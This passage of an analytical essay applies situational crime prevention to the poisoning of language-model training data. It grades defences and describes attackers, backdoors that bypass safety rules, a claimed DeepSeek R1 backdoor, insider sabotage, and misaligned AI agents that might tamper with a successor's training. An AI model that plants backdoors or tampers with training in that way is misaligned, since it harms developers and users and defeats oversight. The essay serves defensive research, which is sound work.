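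| Commercial spammers | Cheap text and thousands of accounts | Sales | Publishing platforms and company blogs | Good for retrieval, poor for training | Widespread attempts to influence retrieval, but no count of their articles in a corpus |
| Covert backdoor attackers | Technical skill and a small amount of text | Espionage, sabotage or getting round safety rules | Any page that strangers can write on | Slow but clear, because they can test the trigger | Laboratory experiments and one unconfirmed claim about a deployed model |
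| Insiders | Legitimate access and knowledge of the filters | Grievance, ideology or recruitment by a foreign state | Private training data and code | Good | Alleged sabotage of training code, but no known case of planted data |

People who plant text for chatbots to find by search can see results quickly, which helps explain why so many do it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked reporters as competitive hot dog eaters, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking.

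Someone who poisons training data may wait most of a year for a new model. A backdoor attacker can then test the backdoor by typing the trigger. Propagandists and marketers can't check their success as easily, because a model that repeats their opinion could have learned it from other writers.

The unconfirmed claim in the table is about a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that a pseudonymous security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, created it by putting text in public code repositories. The text supposedly let users bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne's only cited support is a post that Pliny co-wrote. Pliny later described a similar trick with another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, but it worked through the model's search tool, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*.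 A better test of the DeepSeek claim would be to switch off search and compare the model with a similar one that had not trained on the planted text.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They rank financially motivated criminals low, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical work. This ranking makes sense for serious attacks, such as a backdoor in a programming model, but not for marketing, since posting praise for a mattress takes little skill and usually breaks no law. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, also includes companies that sabotage a rival's model and criminals who sell poisoning as a service, but gives no example of either.

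States have the money to keep trying, but poisoning training data from outside the AI company is unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne call it a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control which documents get through filtering. A state that needs a dependable result might prefer to recruit someone inside the company.

### Insiders

An insider can skip most of the crime script. An outsider might have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents into a corpus, but an employee with access to the training data could add 250 directly. Poisoning a model during fine-tuning can take even fewer examples. Between 50 and 90 were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

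Companies keep most of their fine-tuning data private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on it to come mainly from insiders, who can read the filtering code and write examples that it will miss. They also suspect, without giving evidence, that companies check this data less carefully than web pages. Outsiders could still try to coax a chatbot into biased answers and press the thumbs-up button, in the hope that the developer uses the ratings for training.

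Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause obvious damage, from those working for a state, a rival company or criminals, who plant subtle weaknesses meant to last. The known cases involve grievances and obvious damage, but perhaps only because subtle sabotage goes unnoticed.

The best-known case at an AI company involved code rather than data. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July because of a dispute over resources, but says its official projects were not harmed.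 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the case as a sign that even junior staff could seriously threaten a model.

A US case involving ordinary software had a similar background. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* describes a developer whose responsibilities and system access were reduced in a reorganisation. He then put malicious code on the company's network, which crashed its systems and stopped people from logging in. Both cases suggest companies should be careful about access after a dispute or demotion, but two cases can't show how often sabotage follows such events.

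Insiders take a greater personal risk than outsiders, because their employer knows who they are and may have logs of what they changed. The law may deter them less than it seems to. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court case that settles whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who subvert a model through access they were entitled to use.

A company can also keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data, so nobody can add examples unnoticed. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends this, but its author suspects that leading AI companies don't yet do it. The record is useful only if somebody checks it, and senior executives may have the authority to override the check. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that their current security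 could not stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

AI agents that help build new models can also have an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the possible attackers because such an agent might tamper with its successor's training. They expect models to be able to do this soon.

### Grading the controls

Applying situational crime prevention to training data requires inferring from research in two fields, crime and computer security. Ife and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers in these fields had mostly worked separately, even on ordinary cybercrime. Apparently no one has yet tested the whole approach against poisoning, but there is evidence for some of the individual controls.

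In the table below, "training data" means researchers tried the control on crawled pages, datasets or models. "Other offences" means the evidence comes from spam, vandalism, hacking, paid promotion or propaganda in search results. "Argued only" means the control is supported only by reasoning or calculation. Even the best grade doesn't mean a control has stopped a real poisoner.

| Heading | Control | Grade | Main result or reason |
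|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Curation filters | Training data | 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed Olmo 3's filters |
| | Hash checks on images | Training data | They reject any changed file, but would discard about 60 percent of CC-3M's available images |
| | Comment-aware extraction | Argued only | It would keep out any comment that the software recognised |
| | Accounts and posting limits for comments | Argued only | They would make mass posting slower |
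| | Random order or a delay for Wikipedia's dumps | Argued only | By calculation, a day's delay would leave a fifth as many bad edits |
| | Costlier domain names | Other offences | Spammers moved from .cn to .ru within weeks |
| | Blocklists of propaganda sites | Other offences | Four combined lists caught 35 percent of pages that supported Russian narratives |
| Increase the risks | Patrols by volunteers and bots | Other offences | Reverts on Wikipedia took almost twice as long without one bot |
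| | Checking accounts instead of articles | Other offences | Researchers found 3,755 accounts in a paid promotion network |
| | Tamper-proof records of training data | Argued only | They could show which insider made a change |
| Reduce the rewards | Deduplication | Training data | It made no difference to comments under different articles |
| | Rewriting web pages | Training data | 1.2 percent of gibberish backdoors survived, but 65.3 percent of brand praise did |
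| | Further training on clean data | Training data | It weakened some backdoors and preferences but left others largely intact |
| | Nofollow links | Other offences | Comment spam continued |
| | Blocking card payments | Other offences | Most sellers changed banks, but nearly all counterfeit software programmes closed |
| Reduce provocations | Opt-outs and payment for creators | Argued only | They might satisfy some protesters |
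| | Careful handling of staff disputes | Argued only | Grievances came before both sabotage cases |
| Remove excuses | Rules and warnings | Other offences | Warnings seemed to shorten hackers' intrusions but had mixed effects on their number |

Developers can apply all the controls that researchers have tested on training data. There is much less evidence for the controls on comment sections and other websites, partly because experimenting on a saved page is easier and more ethical than planting text on someone's blog.

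No control in the table works well against every actor. Rewriting works best against odd triggers, blocklists against known publishers, and account checks against marketers, but none of them stops an insider who writes directly to a fine-tuning dataset. A developer therefore needs to decide which offence to prevent before choosing a control, as Clarke advises for crime in general.

Combining controls works best when they miss different things. Suppose 1,000 planted documents go through two filters, each of which misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 documents get through. If both filters miss the same fluent, ordinary-looking documents, 100 get through. Adding a second text filter may therefore help less than limiting who can post, because the limit doesn't depend on how the text reads.

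### Official guidance

Governments have issued advice on many of these controls. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from US and allied agencies and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. Many of these organisations presumably buy or adapt models instead of pretraining their own. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries expanded separate guidance on AI supply chains. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also published this guidance as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

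Most of the advice on poisoning concerns what Clarke would call effort and risk. The IC3 guidance recommends a signed record that staff can add to but not delete from. Under the guidance, anyone who revises the data should sign the change, and training should stop if the record fails its certificate check. These controls would help against insiders, but not against web pages that were already poisoned when the crawler copied them.

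Some of the advice suits language models less well. The IC3 guidance suggests adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but in the 250-document experiments, published about five months later, more clean data did not dilute a simple backdoor. Extra data may still help against general damage and perhaps against false facts.

The guidance also treats an abrupt change in performance as a more likely sign of an attack than a gradual change. Watching for abrupt changes won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Both sets of guidance recommend comparing several models, which might expose poisoned data that reached only one of them. Few developers could afford to pretrain several large models just to compare them.

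The allied agencies suggest that customers require certificates stating that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly sign one without having searched very hard, because the certificate covers only the compromised data it knows about. Customers would learn more from test results showing how well the developer's filters work, and the agencies recommend these too where possible. They call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is too early to prescribe exact methods. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

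NCSC-NZ's guidance says that preventing problems with data is often more effective than detecting them later. This claim agrees with situational crime prevention, but the guidance gives no evidence for it. NCSC-NZ also says that adversaries are already poisoning training data, citing the 2025 guidance, but neither document names a case.

### Determined offenders

People who poison data out of conviction, or on a government's orders, may not care much about effort or reward. Clarke answers this objection for other crimes with the example of aircraft hijacking, which baggage screening virtually eliminated. He argues that all offenders, however determined, take some account of the risks and difficulties they face.

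Airport screening has advantages that a training-data filter lacks. A hijacker must go through the checkpoint in person and may be arrested if the search finds a weapon. A poisoner in another country can send 10,000 documents through a filter and lose nothing if it catches 9,000. Requiring an account on a website or charging $10 for a domain is therefore unlikely to deter a state.

Filters and site controls can stop an attacker they don't deter, by letting through too few poisoned documents for the attack to work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states can't devote large resources to every target, and that being caught could damage their diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation.

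Committed organisers often depend on people who care less. Poison Fountain's developer needs website owners to install its links, and some owners may not bother if AI companies exclude their sites or if there is an easier way to refuse crawling. A control that doesn't stop the organiser could still reduce the number of participants.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can also study a control and find a way round it. Hershkovitz describes an arms race in which defenders struggle to keep up and, citing a study of AI code generators, says that detectors do little better than chance at realistic levels of poison. Banerjee and Aarne give a more worrying example, an attack on fine-tuning data called Phantom Transfer. Even when the researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, the model failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

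This is a strong objection to relying on filters that read the text, but it is weaker against controls that depend on where the text came from. A developer can give less weight to pages anyone can write on, or refuse fine-tuning examples with no recorded author. To get around these controls, an attacker would need a trusted website or an employee's help, which takes more work than rewording a comment.

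Offenders are most likely to adapt where switching is easy, as it was for the spammers who left the .cn domain. Unlike those spammers, poisoners have to wait until a model is finished to see whether a change of method worked.

Forethought suggests that companies may need to restrict details of their filters and audits if attackers could otherwise practise evading them. This would be awkward for open projects such as Olmo, which publish their filters so that other researchers can check and reuse them. Such a project could keep its main pipeline public and withhold only a final check for planted text.

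### Who pays for prevention

Many of the successes Clarke collected came from managers dealing with crime in their own businesses. A shop that fits better locks, for example, loses less stock. But a blogger who moderates comments to protect training data would be doing unpaid work for AI companies, some of which may have copied the blog without permission.

A site owner who considers only the site's own interests will adopt a control if:

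b > c

Here b is the benefit to the site and c is the cost. Including the total benefit to AI developers, d, the control is worth adopting if:

b + d > c

Suppose moderating a forum costs $500 a year, saves its owner $300 in spam and complaints, and is worth $50 to each of ten AI developers. The total benefit is $800, but the owner would lose $200 and so has no reason to moderate. The developers could cover that loss by paying at least $200 between them. But each would do best if the others paid, because a cleaner forum benefits every developer that crawls it, whether or not that developer contributed.

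These controls also inconvenience honest visitors. Clarke records the complaint that situational prevention "punishes" the law-abiding, and a reader who has to open an account to correct a news story might have the same complaint.

The allied agencies place final responsibility for clean data on the organisations that use it. They also recommend that collectors such as Wikipedia randomise their snapshots or hold back edits for review, but they do not say who would pay for this.

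Developers may not spend enough on their own defences either. Hershkovitz writes that many organisations tolerate some risk of poisoning because defences are expensive, slow development or discard good data. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the research and engineering that defence requires. Customers can't see a dormant backdoor, so a developer may gain little competitive advantage by guarding against one.

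The mismatch matters least for comment spam, which site owners already want to stop. Delaying Wikipedia's dumps would mainly benefit the people who download them, so developers could help pay for the delay, perhaps through Wikimedia Enterprise.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share intelligence about threats. If they shared lists of suspicious domains and accounts, developers wouldn't each have to find the same poisoning campaign. Small developers and open projects would need access too, since they have the least money to investigate on their own.

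### A field test with harmless documents

Researchers could test many of these controls without poisoning anything. NIST describes how researchers already insert canaries, artificial and easily recognised examples, into training data to measure what a model memorises. They could plant similar documents to measure how much planted text gets into a crawl or a corpus.

Each document would be a short, true comment containing one unusual but grammatical sentence. A random string would be easier to search for, but a filter might reject it for looking odd. The sentence would be different in every comment, so that deduplication wouldn't remove the comments as copies and a model would have no repeated pattern to learn. The researchers would need the site owners' consent and should give AI developers a list of the documents afterwards.

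They could begin by posting one marked comment on each participating site and recording how many reached the next crawl. They would then choose half the sites at random to introduce a control, such as holding new visitors' comments for review, and post a second set. The moderators shouldn't know which comments are part of the test. The effect of the control would be:

effect = (Ta − Tb) − (Ca − Cb)

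T is the share of marked comments on sites with the control that reach the crawl, and C is the same share for the comparison sites. The letters a and b mean after and before. Subtracting the change at the comparison sites adjusts for anything that affected both groups, such as a crawler visiting more often.

The researchers would need far more comments to test a control in the final corpus than in the crawl. Suppose that half of the comments reach the crawl without the control and a quarter reach it with the control. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 120 comments in each group before the control is introduced and another 120 after. Judging by Graf and colleagues' figures for extraction and filtering, only about 4 percent of comments would reach the final corpus. Detecting a halving there would take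 about 2,600 comments in each group before and another 2,600 after. It would be easier to test the websites' controls at the crawl stage and test the developers' filters separately on saved pages.

Marked comments can't reveal displacement by themselves, because the researchers decide where to post them. The researchers could look for displacement by counting real spam for several months on the participating sites and on similar sites outside the experiment. An increase on the sites without the control would suggest that spammers had moved there, if spam hadn't also risen elsewhere.

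They could also give hired security testers a fixed budget and let them choose which participating sites to post harmless text on. This would show how skilled people respond to a control, although testers paid by the day may be more persistent than a real spammer or less patient than a state. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise similar exercises, in which private security companies try to poison leading models.

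A developer could test its defences against insiders in much the same way. One employee would add marked, harmless examples to a copy of the fine-tuning data, and the company would check whether its records showed the additions and its reviewers caught them before training. The reviewers shouldn't know about the exercise in advance.
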